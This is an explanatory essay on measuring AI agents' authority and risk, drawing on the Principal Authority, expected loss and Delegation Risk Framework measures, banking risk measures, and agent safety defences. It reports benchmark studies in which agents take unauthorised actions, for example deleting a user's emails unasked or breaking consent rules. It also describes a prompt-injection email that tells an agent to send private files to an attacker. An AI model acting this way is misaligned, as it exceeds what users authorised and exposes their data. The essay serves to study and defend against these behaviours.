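| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan, with AI review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

Switching Codex from Ask to Full Access lets it bring about only two more outcomes, changing a password and activating membership of a user group. The main difference is that Codex needs the user's approval for 279 outcomes in Ask mode, but can bring about all 599 alone in Full Access. Auto mode has the same totals as Ask, but an AI reviewer gives the approvals.

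OpenCode and Gemini both have a Plan mode, meant for planning before acting. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool but still lets it run commands. Since commands can also edit files, the agent can reach the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, all of them alone. Gemini's Plan mode removes the ability to run commands, which cuts the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. Chen and colleagues found that in all three products, a tool for running commands is enough to reach most of the listed outcomes. Version B of the office agent is a smaller example of the same effect. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor guide to its authority.

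The researchers also found that some checks on individual commands in Codex and OpenCode could fail to stop a forbidden action, but that these failures mattered less where a separate barrier limited what any command could reach.

Principal Authority can't serve as a budget for a group of agents. In Full Access mode, Codex's assistant can start a second assistant with the same permissions. Each scores 1.000, for a total of 2.000, though together they can bring about only the same 599 outcomes as the first could alone. Chen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a second agent that can act alone doesn't reduce what the first can do. Measures of voting power usually divide a fixed total instead. Suppose A can bring about an outcome alone, and B and C can also do it together. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among players in a game, gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each,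 while Principal Authority gives A 1 and B and C 1/2 each.

The half point for an outcome that needs approval is also a choice, and it doesn't reflect how often the reviewer turns down requests. An AI reviewer or a user who approves everything lowers the assistant's score as much as a careful one does, and Chen and colleagues note that people accept most requests for permission. A company could lower the assistant's score from 0.527 to 0.338 by adding an inattentive reviewer to Gemini's Default mode, with little change in what happens in practice.

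The counts are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers may have missed a way to bring about an outcome, so a system's authority could be higher than its score, and it could need fewer participants than they counted.

### If a wire transfer counted more than a file edit

All 599 outcomes have equal weight, so permanently deleting a database counts as much as tidying the layout of a Python file. The list also covers some kinds of work in far more detail than others. It has 17 outcomes for building software and generating code, but only two for business orders: placing and cancelling them. An agent that could only build software would score 17/599, or 0.028, and one that could only handle orders would score 2/599, or 0.003. A company that spends money through its orders might well think the second agent had more authority. For the two agents to score equally, each order outcome would need 8.5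 times the weight of each software outcome.

Suppose one of the 599 outcomes is a wire transfer, and a company gives it the same weight as 100 file edits. The weights then add to 698. If Codex's assistant can make the transfer alone in Ask mode, its score rises from 0.764 to 0.797. If it needs the user's approval, its score falls to 0.726. With a weight of 1,000, the scores are 0.91 and 0.60, and the result depends mostly on who can approve a single transfer.

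Weights can also change which system ranks higher. Gemini can reach 552 outcomes in its Default mode and OpenCode can reach 537. If OpenCode can reach even one outcome that Gemini can't, giving that outcome a weight of 17 and every other outcome a weight of 1 puts OpenCode ahead, 553 to 552.

Some comparisons hold for any non-negative weights. In Full Access, the assistant can bring about every outcome that it can in Ask mode, and it never needs more help to do so. No such weights can therefore rank Ask mode higher. The same is true whenever one agent's outcomes include another's. If neither agent's outcomes include the other's, either agent can be ranked higher by putting nearly all the weight on an outcome that only that agent can bring about. Inclusion therefore gives exactly the rankings that everyone must accept, however they value particular outcomes.

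Chen and colleagues call equal weighting a "comparison convention" and don't claim that the outcomes are equally harmful, likely or important. Their method allows other weights, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1. A company could choose weights that make its scores reflect its own concerns, but it would have to decide how many file edits a wire transfer is worth, which it can't work out by counting outcomes or participants.

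## Can every power be priced in money?

A company can decide how many file edits are equivalent to one wire transfer by estimating what each would cost if it went wrong. An unwanted payment, a lost database and a leaked price list are different kinds of harm, but each costs someone money. On this proposal, a common unit of power is unnecessary because the harm each power can do is already measurable in money.

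### Expected loss

The usual measure is expected loss:

expected loss = sum over all harms *h* of *p*(*h*) × *c*(*h*)

Here *p*(*h*) is the probability that the harm happens during one job, or over some other fixed period, and *c*(*h*) is what it costs. To use the formula, someone has to estimate how often the agent misuses a power, how far the damage reaches and what repairs cost. A wrongful deletion might affect only the database, or it might delay every order that depends on that data. Repairs could take an afternoon of restoring a backup or months of asking 40,000 customers for their details again.

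These invented figures are for one job by the office agent:

| Misuse | Chance | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 1% | $5,000 | $50 |
| Wrong deletion, no backup | 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Wrong deletion, with backup | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20 |

Deleting is 40 times as risky as paying if there is no backup, but paying is two and a half times as risky as deleting if there is one. The agent's permission to delete is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from a list of permissions which action is riskier.

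Expected loss handles redescription better than the earlier measures. Stating everything in cents multiplies every figure by 100 and changes no comparison. Splitting the payment into 5,000 possible amounts makes no difference either, because the 1 percent chance is split along with it. Expected losses also add up, so an agent with both powers and no backup has an expected loss of $2,050, provided that holding both doesn't make either misuse more likely. (Other summaries of risk don't add so neatly. In an example from the FAIR Institute's *How to Delegate Risk*, one data centre has a 90 percent chance of losing $2 million or less and another has a 90 percent chance of losing $1 million or less, but the matching figure for the pair is $2.5 million.)

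Expected loss, however, measures risk rather than power. The largest loss the agent could cause, regardless of probability, is closer to a measure of power. By that measure, deleting ranks above paying even with a backup, because deleting could cause a $20,000 loss and paying a $5,000 loss. A company deciding how much money to set aside would want the expected loss. If it has little faith in its estimates of how the agent behaves, the largest loss is the safer guide to what needs guarding.

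### How often agents overstep

The chances in the table are invented, and measured ones are hard to get. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of agents doing things their users had not authorised, and built 286 tasks from them. The agent could always finish the job properly, but nothing blocked the unauthorised action. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

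The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of the runs, with rates from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one of GLM 5.3. The rate also depended on the software surrounding the model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 percent of runs in one framework and 18.9 percent in another.

Replacing the office agent's 1 percent with 19.2 percent would be a mistake. It would raise the expected payment loss from $50 to $960, but the researchers built the tasks around known failures, so the 19.2 percent rate doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The rate also covers every kind of overstepping, from posting an unrequested forum reply to deleting files, while the formula needs a separate probability for each harm.

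Tasks in which overstepping did no direct harm made up 36.6 percent of the cases in Zhang and colleagues' study. In one example, a user asks an agent which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some without being told to. The emails turn out to be promotions, so the loss is zero, but the user now has good reason to trust the agent less. The researchers also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would do direct harm. The rates of overstepping were 17.9 percent with harm and 20.8 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that its agents will be much more careful where mistakes cost more.

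*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents in company settings. When a task was unauthorised, agents caused harm before gathering enough evidence to tell that it was in 32.8 percent of runs overall, but GPT-6 Astra did so in only 7.2 percent. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange care for patients. They broke a permission rule in 29 percent of runs when they had read the guidance on consent, and in 39 percent when they hadn't.

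Rare misuse is even harder to measure. To be 95 percent confident that an agent wrongly deletes the database in fewer than one job in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 test jobs with no wrong deletions. The tests would also have to resemble real work. After 286 clean tests, the true rate could still be 1 percent. At that rate, the expected loss without a backup would be $20,000 instead of $2,000.

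### The Delegation Risk Framework

The fullest version of the proposal is the Delegation Risk Framework, the source of the "power budget" described at the start. According to its *About This Site* page, Ozzie Gooen wrote the roughly 100,000 words over a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude. Gooen describes the work as exploratory writing with illustrative numbers and unvalidated formulas.

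The Delegation Risk Framework defines delegation risk as expected loss, which is the probability of each harm times its damage, summed over the harms. Its main worked example is a research assistant that consists of three programs and has a budget of $2,000 a month.

| Program | Harm | Chance | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | misrepresents a paper | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
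| Summariser | leaks proprietary data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | deploys buggy code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | deploys malicious code | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | misroutes a task | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | grants excessive permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

The total is $1,770, so the assistant fits its budget. Gooen then adds a verifier that catches 99 percent of malicious code and puts the new total at $671. That figure leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code, although the example gives no reason to remove it. The listed items add up to $1,671, so the verifier saves $99 a month.

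Anyone can find that slip by adding up the table, but a harm missing from the table is harder to notice and counts as zero. Gooen acknowledges in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Introduction* that the calculation is only as good as its estimates, and that people can't list all the ways a system might fail if they don't fully know what it can do.

Expected losses can be added together, so an organisation can divide a budget for them among its members. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Exposure Cascade*, a board accepts $5 million of expected harm, keeps $500,000 for its own decisions and passes the rest to the chief executive. Each level keeps a share, until 200 employees have $3,000 each. The arithmetic doesn't determine how large each share should be. With the same $5 million, Gooen's cautious company allows each employee $1,000 and his relaxed one allows $7,500. A $3,000 budget also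 doesn't limit how much one decision can lose, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $3 million is an expected loss of exactly $3,000.

Expected loss also depends on who holds a power. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Accounting*, a gem dealer gives a courier a key to the office. If the courier would notice only the gems, the dealer's expected loss is $40. If the courier knows what a competitor would pay for the client list, the expected loss from the same key is at least $5,030. Likewise, a company that puts a more capable model inside an existing agent has to estimate the expected loss from the agent's powers again, without knowing what the new model will identify as valuable.

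The framework has more trouble when it scores power directly. Two of its formulas are:

resource power = sum over all resources of weight × amount

authority scope = sum over all permitted actions of impact

In the first, a resource's weight depends on how easily it converts into other resources, so money gets a high weight. But the office agent's money can buy only what its one payee sells, so no single weight for money would suit every agent.

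The second formula has no unit for "impact". Suppose it is the damage in dollars. Paying and deleting without a backup then have impacts of $5,000 and $2,000,000, which the formula adds up to $2,005,000. If each payment from $1 to $5,000 is listed as a separate action, the payments alone add up to $12,502,500. Paying then looks more than six times as powerful as deleting, though the agent still can't lose more than $5,000 by paying. The sum counts every payment, although the agent can make only one of them. Expected loss avoids this error because the probabilities of these payments can't add up to more than 1.

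In version B of the office agent, the sum also counts the same losses twice, because the stored credentials mean that permission to run code has an impact of at least $2,005,000 by itself. The framework's "capability power" has both problems because it is the number of available actions times their average impact, which equals the sum of their impacts.

The Delegation Risk Framework's second formula for delegation risk is power × agency × misalignment, where agency is how well a simple goal explains the system's behaviour. This could match the first formula only if power were measured in dollars. But the framework's main power score is an average over many possible goals, much like POWER, and the framework doesn't assign it a dollar value.

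### Tokens for access to secrets

Budgets of this kind are older than AI agents. In a 2004 report for the Department of Defense, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed one for classified documents. The government should decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, then allow more sharing until the risk reached that level. JASON argued that trying to minimise the risk of leaks was the wrong aim, according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004).

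Under this plan, the price of access would depend on both a document's contents and how people used it. The Washington Times (2004) quoted the report's view that showing a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy. JASON's sample unit, the token, was the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day.

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, objected that JASON had not explained how to calculate a token's value. Their system, a joint project of IBM and the Department of Defense, multiplies the damage from a leak by the probability of the leak. In their sample settings, the damage grows tenfold with each level of sensitivity. The probability that someone gives in to temptation and leaks a document depends on the document's level and the person's clearance. For a person cleared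 to level 5, it is 5.6 percent for a level-5 document and 27 percent for a level-6 one. Leaving accidental leaks aside, the expected damage from showing this person the level-6 document is about 48 times that from showing them the level-5 one.

These percentages come from a curve the researchers chose, not from records of actual leaks. With the same settings, the curve never puts the chance of a leak below 4.7 percent, even for the most trusted person and the least sensitive document. Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access decision, including a plain yes or no, is a guess about the future, and that it is better to make the guess openly.

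Each employee would have a risk budget that works like a line of credit. Low-risk access would use none of the budget, riskier access would use part of it, and very high-risk access would be forbidden. The researchers also suggested a market in which employees could buy and sell units of risk, so that the units would go to whoever expected to make the best use of them. They built the pricing system into a prototype of an IBM data-analysis system and left the market for later research.

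The token and the IBM system assign a value only to seeing secrets. Comparing that power with paying or deleting would require stating the damage in money, and the researchers left the choice of unit to whoever writes the policy. A brokerage might manage this, because it can estimate what a leaked trading model would cost. The military defines its levels in words. Disclosure of Secret information would do "serious" damage, and disclosure of Top Secret information "exceptionally grave" damage. These words only rank the levels, so making each level worth ten times the one below assigns ratios that nobody has measured. A budget also works only if it stops people in time. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that malicious users may do damage before any safeguards take effect, and an agent working at machine speed could use up its whole budget before anyone reviewed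 the first charge.

### Risk weights in banking

Banks have used a common scale for different kinds of risk since 1988, when the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, agreed on risk weights. A $100 loan to a company counted as $100 of risk, a $100 home mortgage as $50, a $100 loan to a bank in a developed country as $20, and a loan to a developed country's government as nothing. A bank added up the weighted amounts and needed capital, mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, worth at least 8 percent of the total.

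Banks soon exploited the fixed weights. A loan to a solid company and a loan to a shaky one both counted in full, so a bank could sell the solid loans, keep the shaky ones that paid more interest, and report less risk for each dollar of profit. Undrawn credit lines of up to a year required no capital, so banks offered many that lasted 364 days. Greek government bonds kept a weight of zero in European banks until shortly before Greece's 2012 restructuring, in which private holders lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

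A company that gave its agents a budget of points to spend on actions would invite the same behaviour. If every outgoing message used one point, a team short of points would have its agent send one long message containing the whole price list instead of ten short, harmless ones.

Later versions of the rules let large banks estimate risk with their own models. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. They largely agreed on which were riskier, but disagreed about how risky each one was. These differences could have moved an outlier's reported capital ratio from 10 percent to as low as 8 or as high as 12 percent, although most banks fell within a narrower range. Estimates varied most for governments, which rarely default and so provide little data.

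Trading risks gave a similar result. For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), 15 banks calculated risk weights for the same hypothetical portfolio, and the highest result was far above the lowest. About a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that supervisors had imposed on particular banks, usually without publishing them. Much of the rest came from a few modelling choices.

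So the banks agreed on order much better than on amounts, even though they had long records of loans and trades. Firms that run AI agents have much shorter records. They might well agree that deleting a database without a backup is worse than sending a wrong payment, but disagree tenfold about how much worse. Agreement on order is enough to set an approval threshold, but a budget needs the amounts. The final Basel III rules limit how far a bank's models can lower its total, which can't fall below 72.5 percent of what standard weights would give (Bundesbank, 2018). The regulators therefore ended up relying partly on fixed weights again.

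### Insurance and harms without a market price

An insurance premium would be better evidence than a company's own estimate, because an insurer that sets its price too low loses money. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Other insurers would rather not quote a price. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses excluding generative AI harm from general liability policies.

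Even when an insurer quotes a premium, it isn't the same as the expected loss. In an invented case in *Delegation Accounting*, a complicated business has an expected loss of $5,000 a year, but the insurer charges $45,000 because the true figure could be as high as $37,000. A premium also reflects only the losses the policy covers, up to its limit.

Disclosure is difficult to price because nobody can take the information back, and the damage depends on who reads it and what they do next. Legislators sometimes set a figure anyway. When California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020, it let people claim $100 to $750 each if certain personal data leaked because a business had neglected security. At those rates, a leak covering all 40,000 of the office's customers would cost $4 million to $30 million. A 1,000-character message can hold the details of about 20 customers, so a single leaked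 message would cost $2,000 to $15,000. These amounts let us compare a leak with a wrong payment, but legislators chose them, and they don't measure the harm to each customer.

Damage to a company's reputation appears in its accounts only indirectly, through customers who leave or never arrive. The company can compare its sales before and after an incident, but to estimate the cost it has to guess what sales would have been otherwise. The user whose agent deleted a few promotional emails has no lost sales to count.

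Government agencies even put a price on deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used a "value of a statistical life" of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, based on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $74 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7.4 million to prevent one expected death. Courts also award money for pain, which also has no market price. Institutions can therefore agree on a price for such things when they have to, though whether such things ought to have a price is a separate, moral question.

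When an agent can harm third parties, the price put on its power depends on whose losses are counted. A regulator that puts a money value on lives counts everyone's losses, while a company estimating its own expected loss counts only what it will have to pay. If the office agent sends a false accusation that ruins a stranger's business, and the stranger never finds out who sent it, the company's loss is zero.

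## Do the risks of different powers add up?

Suppose a company has decided whose losses count and has put a price on every harm its agents could do. It can add up the expected losses, but the total is only an average. A power that costs $4,000 every month has the same expected loss as one with a 4 percent chance each month of losing $100,000. The company can cover the steady cost from its income, while the rare loss might ruin it. Banks have the same problem with loans and trades, so they also measure how large their losses could be in bad cases. Those measures are in dollars too, but they don't add up the way expected losses do.

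### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk is the figure that a loss will probably not exceed. At the 95 percent level, it is:

VaR(*L*) = the smallest amount *l* for which the chance that *L* ≤ *l* is at least 95%

Here *L* is the loss over a fixed period. If a bank's daily value at risk is $1 million, it should lose more than that on at most one day in twenty.

The figure doesn't depend on how much more the bank loses on those days. According to the Basel Committee's *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book* (2011), a research survey written by a group of central bankers and supervisors, this gives managers a bad incentive. A manager who relies only on value at risk may avoid moderate losses but accept larger ones in the worst 5 percent of cases, when a deposit insurer may have to pay.

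Expected shortfall is the average loss in those worst cases. For a confidence level *α*, such as 0.95, the formula is:

ES(*L*) = (1 / (1 − *α*)) × ∫ VaR*ᵤ*(*L*) d*u*, with *u* running from *α* to 1

Expected shortfall averages the value at risk over every level from 95 to 100 percent, so it rises when the worst losses get larger. But it depends on the rarest losses, which have the fewest records. Value at risk is easier to check against past data because a few extreme losses hardly change it.

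### Four axioms for a measure of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure "coherent" if it has them all. If *R*(*L*) is the risk of a loss *L*, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if *L*₁ is never larger than *L*₂, then *R*(*L*₁) ≤ *R*(*L*₂). A power that never costs more than another can't be riskier.
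- Translation: *R*(*L* + *a*) = *R*(*L*) + *a*. A certain extra loss of $1,000 adds $1,000 to the risk, and $1,000 set aside in advance takes it off again. The risk is therefore an amount of money that the company could hold in reserve.
- Positive homogeneity: *R*(*λL*) = *λR*(*L*) for any positive number *λ*. Doubling every loss doubles the risk, and switching from dollars to cents changes no comparison.
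- Subadditivity: *R*(*L*₁ + *L*₂) ≤ *R*(*L*₁) + *R*(*L*₂). Two risks together are no worse than the sum of the two apart, because they may not both turn out badly at once.

Without subadditivity, a bank could lower its required capital by splitting into smaller companies. Subadditivity also lets a manager delegate. If one trading desk keeps its risk below $3 million and another below $2 million, the manager knows the total is below $5 million without studying how the desks' trades interact. A company that wants to give each of its agents a separate budget needs the same guarantee.

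Expected shortfall is always subadditive, but value at risk sometimes isn't.

### Two powers with a 4 percent chance of loss

Suppose an agent has two independent powers, and each has a 4 percent chance of losing $100,000 in a given month. Taken alone, each power has a 96 percent chance of losing nothing. That is above 95 percent, so its value at risk is zero. The two together have three possible results:

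| Total loss | Chance |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% |
| $100,000 | 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68% |
| $200,000 | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% |

The chance of losing nothing is now below 95 percent, but the chance of losing at most $100,000 is 99.84 percent. The combined value at risk is therefore $100,000, even though the separate values at risk add up to zero. A company that approved each power because that power's value at risk was zero would overlook the combined risk.

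For expected shortfall, take the worst 5 percent of cases. With one power, 4 of those 5 percentage points are losses of $100,000 and the last one is a loss of nothing:

(0.04 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $0) / 0.05 = $80,000

With both powers, 0.16 points are losses of $200,000 and the other 4.84 are losses of $100,000:

(0.0016 × $200,000 + 0.0484 × $100,000) / 0.05 = $103,200

The separate figures add up to $160,000, which is a safe upper limit but well above the true total of $103,200. No fixed amount per power would give the right answer, because either power uses $80,000 of a risk budget if the agent gets it first but only $23,200 if the agent already has the other.

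The confidence level matters too. At 97 percent, each power has a value at risk of $100,000, and so do the two together, so adding the separate figures now overstates the combined value at risk.

The problem in this example doesn't arise when value at risk is used for some kinds of loss, including those that follow a normal distribution. But the Basel Committee's survey found that the conditions guaranteeing this generally don't hold for market losses, where extreme results are too common. Losses from agents are likely to be even closer to the example, since an agent either erases the database or doesn't.

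*Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that if two companies merge and a subadditive rule lets them hold less capital in total than they held separately, the risk that losses exceed their capital can increase. A company that pools the reserves for several agents should therefore check how large a loss the smaller pool would leave uncovered.

### Losses with a shared cause

The calculation above assumed that the two losses were independent. If both powers rely on one password, a thief who steals it can misuse both. The next table keeps each power's chance of loss at 4 percent and changes only how often the losses occur together.

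| Relation between the losses | Chance of losing $200,000 | Expected loss | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.16% | $8,000 | $100,000 | $103,200 |
| A 1% chance of a theft that causes both | 1.09% | $8,000 | $100,000 | $121,800 |
| Always together | 4% | $8,000 | $0 | $160,000 |

Expected loss is the same in every row, so it can't be used to detect a shared cause. Value at risk is misleading because it falls to zero when the largest loss is most likely. Only expected shortfall rises steadily, reaching the full sum of $160,000 when the losses always coincide.

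The difference between independent losses and losses with a shared cause grows with the number of agents. If 100 independent agents each have a 4 percent chance of losing $100,000, the chance of losing more than $1 million in total is about 0.2 percent. If a single fault causes all the losses, there is a 4 percent chance of losing $10 million.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that each agent at a bank have a profile recording what it may do and what evidence shows that it stays within those limits. But banks increasingly build agents on shared platforms. If a platform's template for credentials is too broad, every agent built on it has the same fault, which appears "in none of their Profiles". Hsu and colleagues therefore want the platform to have its own profile, with a ceiling on what any agent built on it can do.

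Past losses may not show that two risks share a cause. According to the Basel Committee's survey, prices that usually move separately tend to fall together in a crash, as they did in 1987, 1998 and 2008. An agent's payments and deletions could likewise go wrong at unrelated times for years, then go wrong together when somebody steals the password that controls both.

### What happened when banks added their risks

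Under the Basel II rules, a bank calculated the capital it needed for credit risk (borrowers not repaying), market risk (changes in prices, interest rates and exchange rates) and operational risk (failed processes, staff errors, faulty systems and outside events). It then added the three amounts, as the Joint Forum's *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010) explains. Many bankers thought this too strict, because the three kinds of loss would rarely peak at once. Estimates of the capital banks could save by allowing for this ranged from 10 to 30 percent.

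Simply adding market risk and credit risk together looked less cautious after the financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Findings on the interaction of market and credit risk* (2009) concluded that the crisis had shown how the two risks can reinforce each other. *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk* (Hartmann, Kwast and Praet, 2009) summarises the research behind those findings, including a study of foreign-currency loans in Austria.

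An Austrian who earns euros may borrow in another currency. If the euro falls, the loan is worth more in euros, so a calculation of market risk alone counts this as a gain for the bank. But each repayment then takes more of the borrower's income, which makes default more likely. A calculation of credit risk that holds the exchange rate fixed leaves out these additional defaults. For borrowers with a weak credit rating, the risk of the loan was 1.5 to 7.5 times the sum of the two risks calculated separately.

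This result is consistent with the researchers' use of expected shortfall, which is always subadditive. Subadditivity means that the risk of *L*₁ + *L*₂ can't exceed the sum of the two separate risks. But each separate calculation held fixed something that in reality moved, so the bank's real loss was larger than *L*₁ + *L*₂.

Other studies in the Basel Committee's survey found ratios both above and below one. In Kupiec's simulated portfolios of company loans, the joint capital requirement ranged from about 0.6 to almost 4 times the sum. Drehmann and colleagues modelled a bank that resembled the UK banking system as a whole, and found that the interaction between interest rates and defaults caused about 60 percent of the fall in its capital after a shock, which implies a ratio of 2.5. Alessandri and Drehmann, who also modelled a UK bank, found a joint figure of just over half the sum at the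 99.9 percent level, partly because the bank could soon charge borrowers more when interest rates rose.

Studies that combined separate company-wide totals nearly always found a ratio below one. The survey gives these studies less weight because they assume that the risks are separable, and a ratio below one follows from that assumption.

Differences in timescale also make risks hard to add. Banks usually measure market risk over a day to two weeks and credit risk over about a year, and the survey found no widely accepted way to combine value at risk over different periods. The harm from an agent's powers can also take different lengths of time to appear. A wrong payment may show up on the next bank statement, while a leaked file may do its damage years later.

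The Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance regulators, interviewed financial firms about how they combined risks. The firms said that the measured benefit of spreading risk depended heavily on how they had divided the risks into categories, although the division has no effect on the real benefit. Their totals therefore failed the redescription test, even though every figure was in money. Few users believed that an event their models gave a 0.1 percent chance per year would happen only once in a thousand years. Most supervisors said they didn't rely much on the models when judging whether a firm had enough capital.

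### Why regulators dropped banks' own models of operational risk

Operational risk is the banking category closest to an agent's mistakes. Basel II let banks with approved systems calculate it with their own models and gave them wide latitude in treating the dependence between losses.

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed ending this. Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* reports that the committee objected to the models' "inherent complexity" and to a "lack of comparability" between banks, which had weakened confidence in the banks' reported capital ratios. The replacement is a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and past losses. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks still planned to use the models in the separate reviews where supervisors consider whether a bank needs extra capital.

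With the formula, regulators accepted a cruder measure of risk and got figures they could compare. *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) criticises the formula as unstable, insensitive to risk and superadditive, meaning it can require more capital from one bank than from the same business split into two.

### Harm that needs more than one power

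Some harms don't exist until an agent has two powers at once, such as the leak that becomes possible when it can both read private files and send messages. Suppose this leak has a 4 percent chance of costing $100,000, and that neither power could do any harm alone. The expected shortfall is zero for each power and $80,000 for the pair. This doesn't contradict subadditivity, because the pair's loss isn't the sum of two zeros:

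*L*(both powers) = *L*(reading) + *L*(sending) + *L*(leak)

With the leak as a separate item, the sum of the three risks is again a safe upper limit. The Basel Committee's survey similarly notes that the axioms apply to losses, and that applying them directly to a bank's positions can lead to underestimating its risk.

A company has to identify the combinations of powers before it can assess their risks. Four powers have 11 combinations of two or more, and 20 powers have more than a million. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a bank can reuse evidence about individual capabilities but must assess each combination it deploys separately.

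Two well-known rules from 2025 identify the combination of powers that most worries security specialists. The programmer Simon Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in the material they read, so an attacker can write an email with instructions for the agent to send private files to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties blocks this attack.

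Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" extends the idea from sending information to making changes of any kind. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule is aimed at attackers, so it does little to prevent an agent from deleting the wrong emails by mistake.

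A budget of points can express the Rule of Two, with one point for each property and a limit of two. But no such budget can express every sensible rule about combinations. Suppose a company wants to forbid these two pairs of powers:

- reading private files and sending messages, which allows a leak
- approving new payees and paying money, which allows a payment to anyone

Suppose an organization assigns points to each power and limits the total an agent can have. It is willing to let an agent read files and approve payees, or send messages and pay money. It wants to forbid two dangerous pairs: reading files with sending messages, and approving payees with paying money. Each forbidden pair must exceed the limit, so the four powers together must total more than twice the limit. But each allowed pair must fit within the limit, so the same four powers must total at most twice the limit. No assignment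 of points can meet both conditions.

### A budget for tail risk

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* applies a risk measure related to expected shortfall to a whole sequence of agent actions. The agent starts a job with 20 points. Before each step, the method generates 200 versions of the step's output and scores the danger of each. It takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5 percent of scores, giving higher scores more weight, and compares that average with the points left.

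If the average fits within the remaining budget, the agent takes the step, and the step's risk comes off the budget. If it doesn't, the agent has to try a different action, and after about three failures the job ends with a safe reply. A risky early step therefore leaves less of the budget for later steps.

The researchers tested the method on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, with four older models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

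| Attack | No defence | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| A hidden trigger planted in advance | 85.2% | 35.2% |

Almost all the benefit against the first two kinds of attack depended on measuring the tail. When the researchers replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, 78.9 percent of attacks in the user's request and 46.8 percent of attacks in material the agent read succeeded, about the same as with no defence. Removing only the extra weight on the worst scores raised the success rate for attacks in the user's request from 45.2 to 62.5 percent. That is surprising, because under the published settings the worst score in the tail counts only about 5 percent more than the mildest.

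The method also raised GPT-5.2's safety score on Agent-SafetyBench from 0.625 to 0.908. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can finish ordinary office tasks while under attack, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5 to 3.9 percent, and the share of tasks completed rose from 56.7 to 63.3 percent.

For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the paper reports a false positive rate of 36.7 percent and a false negative rate of 3.9 percent. The false positive rate is the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete for any reason, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, so these aren't error rates in the usual sense. By the same count, an agent with no defence has a false positive rate of 43.3 percent, even though it has nothing that could raise a false alarm.

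The method takes 2.34 times as much computing as running the agent undefended. Its 200 samples are few for studying rare events, with only about an 18 percent chance of including a one-in-a-thousand outcome. The researchers acknowledge that biased scoring could block harmless work or miss real dangers. When they deliberately corrupted 10 percent of the scores, attacks succeeded only slightly more often, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 63.6 to 59.4 percent.

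The points are also not a reliable way to compare harms, because part of each score comes from a formula with weights that the researchers set by hand. The formula starts from 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, depending on the level of risk, then multiplies by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending or 2.2 for something irreversible. Outside recipients and personal data each add a further multiplier, so sending personal data outside scores higher than either feature would alone. The risk level depends partly on whether the tool's name contains words such as "delete" and "email". For the office agent, a tool named "delete_database" would get 6 × 2.2 = 13.2 points, and a tool named "send_email" would get at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 38.9 for any message to an outside address. Before a language model's rating adjusts these figures, the formula therefore treats one outside email as about three times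 as dangerous as erasing every customer record.

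## How well do risk scores for agent actions work?

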